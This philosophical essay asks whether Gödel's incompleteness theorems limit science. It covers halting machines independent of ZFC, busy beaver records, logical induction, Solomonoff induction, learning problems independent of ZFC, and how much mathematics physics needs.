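
A computer could search for a contradiction in ZFC by going through all the proofs in ZFC, ringing a bell and stopping if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Whether the bell will ever ring is a better example of a physical question that axioms leave open than Goldbach's conjecture, which may turn out to be provable.

The axioms of arithmetic settle whether the bell will ring within the first billion steps, because that is a finite calculation. If ZFC is consistent, the bell will never ring, but by the second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove this. ZFC could refute the statement "the bell never rings" only by proving that the bell will ring, which would be a falsehood about the whole numbers. Assuming that ZFC proves no such falsehood, the statement is independent of ZFC.

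This machine can be surprisingly small. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. A state is roughly a line in the machine's table of rules, and it gives the machine's action for each symbol it might read. To save states, their machine tests a statement about graphs instead of searching through proofs. The logician Harvey Friedman had found that this statement implies the consistency of ZFC. However, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, he has not published a proof of the result they relied on.

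Later machines search for a proof of 0 = 1 directly. They use ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the two systems prove exactly the same statements about which machines halt. BusyBeaverWiki lists the records:

| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
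| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The number fell from 432 to 215 within eleven days in October 2026. People used AI models to help find some of these machines and to write computer-checked proofs about the last three, including the current record. A machine with 215 states and two symbols has 430 instructions, which take up about half a kilobyte. The laws governing the machine are very short and completely known, but ZFC still leaves a question about its future open.

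A stronger system can settle that question, but it can't settle the same question about a slightly larger machine. In February 2026 Matthew House added the axiom of choice and an axiom about very large infinite sets to Wade's 432-state machine. The resulting machine has 493 states, only 61 more than Wade's, and its behaviour is independent of the stronger theory.

The independent statement is about an idealized computer that never breaks down and gets more memory whenever it needs it. A real computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states, so within that many steps it either stops or starts repeating itself. A finite calculation therefore settles everything it will ever do, even if nobody could carry the calculation out. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out that an undecidable problem always has an infinity hidden in it, such as infinitely many particles or infinite precision.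 For the idealized computer, the infinity is in the time and the memory.

### Black ravens

"This machine never stops" has the same logical form as "all ravens are black". One observation can refute either claim, but no number of observations can prove it. The observation could also be wrong, since someone may have painted the raven white, or a faulty chip may have falsely signalled that the machine stopped. The machine's result is easier to verify, because the machine could print the contradiction it found for anyone to check.

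It's therefore reasonable to ask whether Gödel's theorem adds anything to Hume's problem of induction. For claims that only observation could support, it adds nothing. A biologist who was never certain that all ravens are black is no worse off when she learns that she can't be certain about the machine either.

Hume's problem is how to get from observations to laws, but we already know the laws this machine follows, because we wrote them. So we might hope to deduce that it never stops, which we cannot do for the colour of ravens.

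Axioms can sometimes settle whether a machine will stop. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* announced two other machines that Yedidia had built. One has 4,888 states and stops only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The other has 5,372 states and stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, is false. For ten years, people could only run the second machine and see whether it stopped. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independent checking programs accepted it. We now know that the second machine will never stop, which we could not have learned by running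 it for any length of time.

Anyone who relies on ZFC alone cannot use this solution for the machine that searches ZFC. So the theorem adds a little to Hume's problem. Even if someone solved the problem of induction and we knew the exact laws and initial state, we might still be unable to derive some general fact about the future from the axioms we accept.

We could settle the question by adding "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom. Our grounds would be partly that ZFC's axioms seem true of sets, and partly that mathematicians have used them for about a century without finding a contradiction. The second reason is the kind of inductive argument scientists use all the time. This favours the view that science escapes the theorem's limits, since scientists already know how to act on well-supported claims they cannot prove. But they give up the kind of certainty that the Riemann machine now offers.

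### What a long run without stopping tells us

Suppose the ZFC machine has run for years and the bell has not rung. The machine goes through its steps in a fixed order, so its early steps are not a fair sample of the later ones. This makes a silent step different evidence from a black raven, because ravens can be sampled at random. If we catch a thousand that way and all are black, it is unlikely that a tenth of all ravens are white.

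In this case, the machine's failure to find a contradiction so far is very little evidence that ZFC is consistent. A crude version of the machine would try every string from a 20-symbol alphabet in order of length. If it had checked a billion strings per second since the universe began to expand, it would by now have got through the strings of about 20 symbols. Hardly anything of interest in set theory has a proof that short. Mathematicians have examined far longer proofs by choosing which ones to look at, so their experience is much better evidence of consistency than the machine's search.

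Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives a more optimistic result. It assumes a computable probability distribution over running times. For any small probability, one can then compute a time T such that a program still running at T has less than that probability of ever stopping.

The result depends mostly on the assumed probability distribution over running times. The probabilities of all running times must add up to 1, so any distribution gives little probability to very late times. A program that is certain to stop, but only after an extremely long time, therefore counts as unlikely to stop. Calude and Stay themselves call the choice of distribution "paramount".

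They also have an argument that doesn't depend on this choice. If a program of N bits stops at step t, then t can be described as "the step at which this program stops", which takes only slightly more than N bits. Most large numbers have no description that short. So once the program has run for somewhat more than 2²ᴺ steps, this rules out nearly all later times as stopping times, and the proportion still possible shrinks towards zero.

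But the theorem is about times, and a single remaining time is enough for a particular program to stop. To get the probability that it will stop from the proportion, we would again have to assume something about how likely it is to stop at each time.

Nobody could wait long enough to use the result, either. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, and their threshold for a program of that length is more than 10²⁰⁹⁷ steps. They point out that the threshold also depends on the programming language. If a language were designed so that a one-bit program tested the Riemann hypothesis, the threshold would be tiny, but nobody would have learned anything about the hypothesis. They recommend an "honest" language but don't define it exactly.

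For very short programs, a limited run can be enough to establish that a program will never stop. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) ran every program of up to 84 bits in one language for 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never stop. Without the proof, the run would have shown only that those programs had not stopped yet. In a toy example from Calude and Stay with eight three-bit programs, six are still running after step 5, and four of those eventually stop. The last of them stops at step 16, so any of the eight that runs longer will run forever.

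Every program length has a last stopping time like this, but no program can calculate it for every length. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running each program until that time and seeing whether it had stopped. The same argument shows that no computable bound covers every program that halts. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this into the busy beaver game, in which the goal is to find the longest-running Turing machine among those with n rules that eventually stop (Quanta Magazine, 2025). BB(n) is the number of steps that machine takes.

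The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870, which researchers established by checking 181,385,789 machines with a proof assistant, according to Feedbagel's *Researchers Formally Verify Fifth Busy Beaver Value S(5) = 47,176,870*. A five-state machine that runs for longer than that will never stop. Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates* reports a six-state machine, found by Pavel Kropitz, that stops only after at least a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on) steps. Anyone watching that machine would have become confident, on excellent inductive grounds, that it runs forever.

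Ordinary mathematics has similar cases. A standard formula, li(x), estimates the number of primes up to x, and it has been too high in every check up to 10¹⁹. A program searching for the first exception would seem to run forever. But there is a proof that the formula is too low near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, as plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* recounts from work by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen.

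If the 215-state machine that searches ZF ran for BB(215) steps without ringing the bell, the bell would never ring. An experiment of finite length would therefore settle whether ZFC is consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove, for any number b, that b steps are enough. If it could, ZFC could also prove by direct calculation that the bell does not ring within b steps, and so prove its own consistency.

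## Whether probabilistic inference escapes the limits

Probability theory is the standard account of how scientists should change their confidence in a claim as evidence comes in. It allows us to think it 99% likely that a certain machine never stops, even though ZFC cannot prove it, but someone still has to work out that probability. The philosopher Hilary Putnam set two conditions for a general theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. Its language should be rich enough to express the hypotheses of science, and its probabilities should be accessible enough for a learning machine to use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these conditions conflict as soon as the language contains arithmetic.

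### Coherent beliefs about arithmetic

Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require certainty about every logical consequence of what is certain. A coherent reasoner who is certain of PA's axioms must therefore be certain of all its theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this is with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, the axioms imply it, so the reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without doing the calculation.

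Suppose a program could calculate coherent probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic, to any requested accuracy, and gave PA's axioms probability 1. We could then use it to complete PA. We list all the sentences and start with the first one, A. The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, so at least one is positive. We calculate both to increasing accuracy until one is definitely positive, and accept that sentence. Suppose it is A. For the next sentence, B, the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not-B" add up to the probability of A, so again at least one is positive, and we accept B or not-B in the same way. Continuing this way, we accept every sentence or its negation, and the sentences accepted so far always have a positive joint probability.

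The accepted sentences are consistent with PA, because any combination that PA refutes has probability 0. They include every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0. A machine can also check whether we accept a given sentence, by running the procedure until it reaches that sentence. The accepted sentences would therefore form a complete and consistent set of axioms that includes PA and that a machine can check. Gödel's first theorem, in Rosser's version, rules this out, so the program cannot exist.

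Mercier and colleagues remark that their result is perhaps unsurprising, because no program can determine which sentences PA proves. That fact alone doesn't establish the result. Coherent probabilities can also equal 1 for sentences that PA doesn't prove, so a program that calculated them would not necessarily identify the theorems. The proof also needs the step of following the positive probabilities.

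The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a further condition, which seems natural for a scientist: the probability that all numbers have a property should be the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers have it. If the bell on the machine that searches ZFC for a contradiction never rings, PA proves for each n that the bell stays silent for the first n steps. Each of these claims then has probability 1, so Gaifman's condition gives probability 1 to "the bell never rings" before anyone has switched the machine on. Mercier and colleagues show that the same reasoning, repeated for more and more complicated sentences, gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. By a theorem of Tarski's, no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can calculate them.

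Gaifman and the mathematician Marc Snir avoided this problem by requiring only that one can define the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", and combinations of them. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the arithmetic the language was supposed to supply. That is a fair objection to a general theory of evidence, but a statistician comparing three hypotheses about a coin doesn't need probabilities for all of arithmetic. For any finite list of sentences, a program can store a table of coherent probabilities. So the theorem rules out a universal method but doesn't rule out any particular inference.

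A program can approach coherent probabilities in the limit. It goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless it contradicts PA together with those already accepted. The program can't tell that no contradiction exists, so it accepts sentences provisionally and changes its verdict if it finds one. Its verdict on any given sentence changes only finitely many times. Averaging several sets of verdicts that start from different empirical assumptions gives probabilities between 0 and 1 that change with evidence.

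Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice, because we can never tell how close the current values are to the final ones. Statisticians also rely on methods whose guarantees hold only as the sample size approaches infinity, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a computable method that each day assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, while a slower process supplies it with theorems. The probabilities are coherent only in the limit, but they become sensible in many ways before that.

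"Logical Induction" defines good probabilities by treating them as share prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a program that computes each day's trades in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper's algorithm finds such prices by keeping each trader within a budget, combining more and more traders into one, and setting prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

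Many useful properties follow from this criterion, because a trader could profit if one of them failed. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the proof appeared and then gain 10 cents on a new share every day. The prices of theorems therefore approach $1. By similar arguments, the final prices are coherent.

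The price of an independent sentence settles strictly between $0 and $1. If it fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total but owning more and more shares. Since no one can ever refute the sentence, the shares might all turn out to be worth $1 each, so the possible profit would have no limit.

If the algorithm works from PA, it therefore never approaches certainty that PA is consistent. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to PA having no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. Similarly, if a program never stops, the algorithm comes to assign a very low probability to the program stopping within f(n) steps, even if PA can't prove that it runs forever. A sensible person would think much the same about the machine that searches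 ZFC, that the bell will stay silent for as long as anyone could listen, but that we can't be certain it will never ring.

No program can calculate how long one has to wait for such beliefs. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would be within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether PA proves a sentence by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price too low for a theorem. One of the two must turn up, because the price of a sentence that PA doesn't prove settles below $1. But no algorithm can determine what PA proves. If one could, it would solve the halting problem, since whenever a program halts, PA proves that it halts.

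The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. We could set every price to zero on day 23, and the prices would still meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also point out that the algorithm can't satisfy Gaifman's condition, because no computable method whose beliefs become coherent in the limit can.

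### Putnam's diagonal argument

These results concern beliefs about mathematics, but in 1963 Putnam proved a similar limit for predicting observations. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a formal logic of induction.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a simple version of the argument. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and before each bit it gives a probability that the bit will be 1. No computable predictor can become correct on every sequence that a program can generate, because a program can run the predictor on the bits so far and always choose a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half.

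For example, take Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of 1s so far and divides by the number of bits plus two. If we choose 1 whenever there is a tie, we get:

| Bits so far | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Bit we choose |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

The sequence just alternates, but Laplace's rule never learns this obvious pattern. We could have the predictor give a 90% probability to the alternation continuing as long as the bits have alternated so far, and use Laplace's rule otherwise. The same procedure then produces 110010101…, which the improved predictor also fails to learn. If we added a test for this sequence, the procedure would produce another one that the new predictor fails to learn.

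The sequence is always computable, because the program that generates it is just the predictor with a few lines added, so some other predictor gets every bit right. Putnam's argument shows that every method fails on some sequence, but not that any single sequence defeats every method. It therefore doesn't show that any regularity in nature is impossible to discover. There is also no reason to think that natural processes work by running our predictor and producing the opposite of what it predicts.

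The argument adds something to Hume's problem of induction. Even if we grant that the world follows a program, no computable method of prediction succeeds in every such world.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

A single predictor can learn every computable pattern if the predictor itself doesn't have to be computable. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed several ways of combining all possible predictors into one. The simplest gives every computable predictor a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the probabilities they assign to whole sequences.

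To see how well this works, charge a predictor a penalty of −log₂ p whenever it gave probability p to the bit that actually came. It pays nothing if it was certain and right, 1 if it gave the bit a probability of one half, and 2 if it gave it a quarter. The total penalty is then −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the whole sequence. Let M(x) be the mixture's probability for a sequence x, and let m(x) be the probability from one predictor with weight w. Because M(x) is a sum that includes w × m(x), it is at least that large. Taking logarithms, we get

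−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) − log₂ w.

The mixture's total penalty therefore exceeds that of any computable predictor with weight w by at most −log₂ w, however long the sequence is. If a predictor with weight 1/1024 is always certain and right, the mixture's total penalty never exceeds 10. Each time the mixture gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less, its total penalty grows by at least 1, so this can happen at most ten times in an infinite sequence.

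Putnam's argument shows that this mixture is uncomputable. If a program could calculate it, we could generate a sequence that the mixture never learns, even though some computable predictor gets that sequence right. The difficulty is that no program can list exactly the predictors that work, because some programs run forever without producing the next prediction.

The mathematician Leonid Levin found a way to include the programs that get stuck. When a program stops producing output, some of its probability goes missing, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than one. With these programs included, a machine can list the whole pool and approximate the mixture's probability for any sequence with estimates that rise toward the true value. However, a prediction is one such probability divided by another. As both estimates rise, their ratio can go up or down, so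 the estimates of the prediction converge, but we never know how close they are.

Sterkenburg doubts that this achieves much. Anyone who uses the predictor has to stop calculating and announce a prediction. If a program can determine when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, we can't really carry out the method. Admitting all predictors that a program can approximate in the limit doesn't solve the problem, because Putnam's argument also applies to that larger class.

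Solomonoff suggested that his predictor could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Supporters also think it justifies Occam's razor, since it gives more weight to sequences with short descriptions. But how short a description is depends on the programming language, and for a particular sequence two languages can give very different probabilities. Sterkenburg shows that any computable method counts as an approximation to the universal predictor if we choose the language to suit it. He also argues that the predictor succeeds because it includes every computable predictor, not because it gives simple ones more weight. This seems right, and it means the theory gives scientists little guidance on which method to use.

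A less ambitious version does work. It mixes all predictors that run within a fixed time limit, replacing any late prediction with one half. A program can list these predictors and calculate their mixture, and the same bound on the penalty holds. The mixture learns every pattern that some predictor in the pool can learn, though it takes longer to run than the limit allows. A scientist can therefore have a computable method with a strong guarantee for a restricted class of patterns. Sterkenburg advises thinking hard about what such restrictions should be, because every method we can run has some.

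### Updating on exact measurements

Suppose we settle on a single model and only want to update it when a measurement comes in. If there are finitely many possible results, this is simple in principle. The probability of a hypothesis given a result is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the result. This formula fails for an exact measurement of a continuous quantity, because each exact value has probability zero. Other definitions cover this case, but Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) show in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that a program can't always calculate the probabilities they define.

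In their simplest example, someone tosses a coin and then picks a random number between 0 and 1. On heads, they pick a fraction, using a rule that gives every fraction a chance. On tails, they pick any real number, which will almost certainly not be a fraction. Someone who knew the number exactly could infer how the coin fell. But any finite string of digits could begin either a fraction or a number that isn't one, so a program that reads the digits one by one can never work out the right probability of heads.

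The main result uses a model that encodes the halting problem. In a simplified version, we choose a whole number n at random, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3, and so on. We then produce a number X between 0 and 1 by tossing a coin for each of its binary digits, except that the kth digit is 0 if the nth computer program stops at exactly step k. This model is computable, because we only have to run the nth program for k steps to know whether to toss a coin for the kth digit.

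Now suppose we learn X exactly and want to know which n produced it. Compare n with another number, m, whose program we know runs forever. If the nth program also runs forever, X doesn't change their relative probability. If the nth program stops at step k, n becomes twice as probable relative to m when the kth digit is 0, and impossible when it is 1. We could therefore use a program that calculated the updated probabilities to determine whether the nth program stops. Since no program can determine this for every n, the updated probabilities are uncomputable, even though the model is easy to simulate.

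If X is rounded to 20 digits, we can calculate the answer, because only programs that stop within the first 20 steps can affect those digits. Ackerman and colleagues prove that updating is also computable if the measurement includes an independent random error with a known, sufficiently smooth distribution. In the simplified model, such an error blurs the later digits, so a program that stops after a billion steps makes almost no difference to the probability of what we observe.

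Real instruments round their readings and have errors, so this result rules out a general algorithm for an idealised kind of inference that scientists don't perform. It does matter to people who write statistical modelling software, because they can't support exact conditioning for every model a user can describe. For most scientists, time is the greater obstacle. Ackerman and colleagues note that some updates are believed to take too long to compute even when there are finitely many possibilities. For example, modern cryptography assumes that some functions are easy to calculate but very hard to reverse, and recovering a random input from the output of such a function is an updating problem.

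### Learning problems that depend on set theory

*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning task for which it can be neither proved nor disproved from the ZFC axioms that some method succeeds. The result became widely known when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2019. The learner sees points drawn at random from an unknown probability distribution and has to name a finite set that will contain nearly all future points. The distribution is spread over a finite or infinite list of points, so such a set always exists.

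If the points are whole numbers, the task is easy. The learner names every number up to the largest seen. After n draws, the next number falls outside this set only if it is larger than all n before it. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest, so this happens with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

This method fails if the points can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, because no list contains all of them. But if the continuum hypothesis is true, one can order these numbers so that each has a list of all the numbers before it. The learner finds the sampled point that comes latest in this order, takes its list, and names that point together with everything up to and including the sampled point furthest down the list. This set is finite, and a new point falls outside it with probability at most 2/(n + 1), since only two of the sampled points determine the set.

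If the set of real numbers is sufficiently larger than the continuum hypothesis says, no learner succeeds. ZFC is compatible with both possibilities, so it can neither prove nor disprove that the task is learnable. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that no simple measure of complexity like those that work for ordinary classification can determine which tasks of this type are learnable.

But their learners are set-theoretic functions, not programs. The learner just described depends on an ordering of all the real numbers that nobody can write down, and on a separate list for each number. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, objects that no algorithm solves the task, so for actual machines the answer is definitely no. This seems convincing. Moreover, if we record each point to finitely many digits, we can list the possible readings, and the method for whole numbers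 works without any assumption about set theory.

Mathematicians have since found more examples. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) mentions three other kinds of learning in which this happens and adds one where the class of possible rules looks simple. The class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way, is only two. In ordinary classification, any class with a finite VC dimension is learnable.

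Ordinary classification has a different limit, which comes from Turing and doesn't depend on set theory. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that no algorithm can determine, for every class of rules, whether the class is learnable. For any program, we can build a class of rules that, for each step k the program reaches, can label the first k whole numbers in every possible way. This class has finite VC dimension, and is therefore learnable, exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always recognise learnable classes could therefore solve the halting problem.

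This problem arises only for someone who has to judge arbitrary classes of rules. Researchers normally choose their own class, and they can choose one they know to be learnable.

### Being right in the end

The best argument that science can answer questions that proof can't relies on methods that may change their answer and never have to indicate that it is final. The argument doesn't use probabilities. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently studied these methods in 1965. A problem is decidable in the limit if such a method settles on the right answer in every case after finitely many changes.

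The halting problem is decidable in the limit. One method starts with the answer "it runs forever", runs the program, and switches to "it stops" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once, and the final answer is always correct. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the method's answer for this program is correct from the first step, although ZFC cannot prove it.

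Scientists already accept this standard for general laws. We assert that all ravens are black until we find one that isn't, without ever declaring the search complete. There seems to be no reason to reject the same standard for claims about programs. Solomonoff's predictions and coherent probabilities for arithmetic are also attainable by this standard, since a program can approximate them in the limit.

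The method may give the wrong answer for a very long time, as it would for Kropitz's six-state machine. We could not tell from the method itself that the answer was wrong, and no program can calculate in general when the answer has become final.

Some problems are not decidable even in the limit. One is whether a program stops on every input. Suppose a method could decide this in the limit, giving a "yes" or "no" at each stage that it may later revise. We could then write a program Q that contains a copy of its own text, much as Gödel's sentence refers to its own code. On input n, Q runs the method on Q's text and stops as soon as the method answers "no" at stage n or later.

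The method fails on Q in every case. If it eventually settles on "no", then Q finds a "no" on every input and always stops, so the right answer is "yes". If it settles on "yes", say from stage 1,000 onwards, then Q never stops on input 1,000, so the right answer is "no". If its answer keeps changing forever, it never settles on the right one.

The same thing can happen with observations. Suppose a physicist has an unlimited supply of numbered atoms and wants to know whether every one of them eventually decays. No observation can refute this, because an atom that is still intact may decay later, and no finite number of decays can prove it. Imagine that the first atom stays intact as long as she answers "yes" and decays only after she answers "no", and that each later atom then does the same in turn. Whichever answer she settles on is wrong, because one atom lasts forever if she settles on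 "yes" and they all decay if she settles on "no".

The philosopher Kevin Kelly argues from such parallels that uncomputability is the problem of induction inside mathematics. The later steps of a computation are like observations not yet made, and a program with limited time has to generalise from the steps completed so far. In *Uncomputability* (2003), Kelly recommends treating uncomputable problems as we treat empirical ones, by looking for methods that converge to the truth without signalling when they have reached it. He credits the basic idea to Putnam and Gold in the published version (2004).

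The proofs support this comparison because the physicist and the method for testing programs fail for the same reason. But a mathematician knows the program's rules, so she can sometimes prove that it stops on every input.

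## How much mathematics physics depends on

The argument that physics inherits Gödel's limits assumes that physicists need the mathematics in which those limits arise. Philosophers have examined this assumption mainly to find out whether numbers exist.

### The indispensability argument

W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without. These theories need numbers and functions, so we have the same kind of reason to believe in numbers as in electrons. Putnam's example was Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/d². It covers every combination of masses and distances, and Putnam saw no way to state it without referring to real numbers. Quine added that an experiment always tests a whole body of assumptions together, including the mathematics behind the prediction, so a success supports the mathematics as well.

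The philosopher Penelope Maddy objected that scientists don't treat evidence this way. They calculate ocean waves as if the water were infinitely deep, but they don't take the success of the calculation as evidence that it is.

Even if Quine and Putnam are right, their argument supports only as much mathematics as science needs. Quine accepted this, and regarded the largest infinities of set theory as "mathematical recreation". So it matters how strong the mathematical axioms used in physics have to be.

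### Feferman's weak axioms

The axioms physics needs may be very weak. Feferman notes that, apart from basic calculations, physicists mostly use analysis (the theory behind calculus), algebra and geometry, and rarely need deeper facts about whole numbers. ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, is enough for all this, and he saw "not a shred of evidence" that physics would ever need more. He conjectured that all scientifically applicable mathematics fits into a system that is a conservative extension of Peano arithmetic (PA), which means it proves nothing new in PA's language.

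Solomon Feferman named his formal system W after Hermann Weyl, who in 1918 had rebuilt much of analysis from the whole numbers. W includes real numbers, functions and the infinite-dimensional spaces of quantum mechanics, but lacks some general principles of ordinary analysis. For instance, W proves that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a least upper bound, but not that every bounded set does. Physicists rarely notice the difference, because in practice they take limits of sequences.

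A system can include real numbers and still prove nothing about whole numbers that PA doesn't. A simpler system than W, ACA₀, shows how. It adds sets of whole numbers to PA, with axioms by which, for each arithmetical property, the numbers that have it form a set. Suppose PA doesn't prove some statement A about numbers. Then some structure satisfies all of PA's axioms but makes A false. We can add to this structure every set of its numbers that an arithmetical property defines. The axioms of ACA₀ now hold, and A is still false, because we haven't changed the numbers. So ACA₀ doesn't prove A either. The proof for W is longer.

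Feferman's thesis is a conjecture about scientific practice, and nobody can prove it without a definition of "scientifically applicable". He supported it by working through the mathematics that physicists use. If the thesis is right, physicists can remain neutral about the continuum hypothesis and every axiom that goes beyond PA.

PA is incomplete, so the thesis doesn't show that physics escapes incompleteness. Weaker axioms also leave more questions open. ZFC proves everything PA proves, so any statement about whole numbers that is independent of ZFC is also independent of PA.

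Some statements that ZFC does settle are independent of PA. *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics* (Feferman 2006) describes one that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found in 1977, a variant of Ramsey's theorem. In the simplest case of Ramsey's theorem, if we colour every pair among six people red or blue, some three of them will have all their pairs in one colour. The general theorem allows any number of colours, and groups of any size n instead of pairs. A big enough crowd then always contains a team of the required size in which every group of n has the same colour. Paris and Harrington numbered the people and also required the team to have at least as many members as its lowest number. The theorem remains true, but PA can prove it only for each particular n, not for all n at once.

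We could program a computer to take n, the number of colours and the required team size, and search for a big enough crowd. The computer would always finish, and PA proves this for each particular input. But a physicist using only the axioms of W could not prove the general law that it always finishes. Feferman could reply that no physicist has needed such a law, and he notes that none of the known examples was a problem mathematicians had already been trying to solve. His thesis is about the mathematics scientists have needed so far, and it leaves open whether their theories have consequences that this mathematics can't prove.

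### Geometry in place of numbers

The philosopher Hartry Field tried to remove numbers from physics. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), he restated Newton's theory of gravity using only points and regions of space and time. He replaced coordinates with relations such as "y lies between x and z" and "x is as far from y as z is from w". He described the gravitational field by comparing how much it differs between pairs of points, without giving any point a numerical value.

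Field proved that these relations fix a system of coordinates, apart from the choice of units, origin and axes. A physicist can therefore translate a problem into numbers, calculate, and translate the answer back. Field claimed that using numbers is only a convenience, because mathematics never yields a conclusion about space or matter that the geometrical theory didn't already imply.

Stewart Shapiro objected in 1983 that Field's geometry contains arithmetic. We can choose one point to stand for 0 and another for 1, and continue along the line in equal steps. Tarski's geometry can't define this row of points, but Field's theory can, because it refers to regions as well as points. The row is the smallest region that contains 0 and the next point after each of its points. We add two numbers by laying one length after the other.

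Multiplication uses similar triangles. To multiply a by b, we draw two lines that cross at 0. We mark 1 and a on the first line and b on the second, then join 1 to b. The line through a parallel to this joining line meets the second line at a × b.

This is all the arithmetic that Gödel's coding requires. The coding produces a sentence that mentions only points and regions and is true exactly when Field's theory doesn't prove it. If the theory is consistent, it can't prove this sentence. But set theory can, because it can build a model of Field's space out of real numbers, which shows that the theory is consistent. The mathematics therefore proves something about space that Field's theory can't prove alone.

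Field replied that something can follow from a theory without being provable in it. If "region" covers every possible collection of points, the sentence is true in every space that satisfies the theory. It was therefore already a consequence of the theory, and set theory only helps us find it. This saves his claim, but it relies on a kind of consequence that no machine can check in general.

Shapiro's argument also weakens the reply that independent statements belong to arithmetic and never to physics. Feferman said that the specifically physical laws might be complete, but in Field's theory we can't separate arithmetic from physics by vocabulary, because its Gödel sentence is about space.

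Shapiro's independent statement is in the language of physics, but it seems to make no physical difference. If we keep to axioms and proofs that a machine can check, there are possible spaces in which the axioms hold and the statement is false. In such a space, the row of equally spaced points includes some that no finite number of steps from 0 would reach. Every construction with finitely many steps gives the same result as in ordinary space, so no measurement could tell the two apart or settle whether the statement is true. The coding also requires space to be infinitely large or infinitely divisible, and nobody knows whether it is either.

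### A spin model that needs the continuum hypothesis

One proposed model of quantum mechanics uses set theory. Physicists can produce pairs of electrons whose spins always come out opposite when measured along the same direction. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that the predictions of quantum mechanics conflict with a natural explanation for this, which is that each electron carries a hidden, fixed answer, "up" or "down", for every direction.

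Of three directions at 120° to each other, at least two must have the same answer, because only two answers are possible. Averaged over many electrons and the three pairs of directions, the answers therefore agree at least 1/3 of the time, but quantum mechanics predicts 1/4.

In 1982 Itamar Pitowsky found a way around Bell's argument. He described a function that assigns "up" or "down" to every direction, with opposite answers for opposite directions. Among the directions at angle θ from any given direction, the fraction with the same answer as that direction is cos²(θ/2), as quantum mechanics requires. This is 1/4 for 120°. In any set of three directions, at least two still have the same answer, but Bell's argument depends on an average over all such sets, and Pitowsky's function is so irregular that this average isn't defined.

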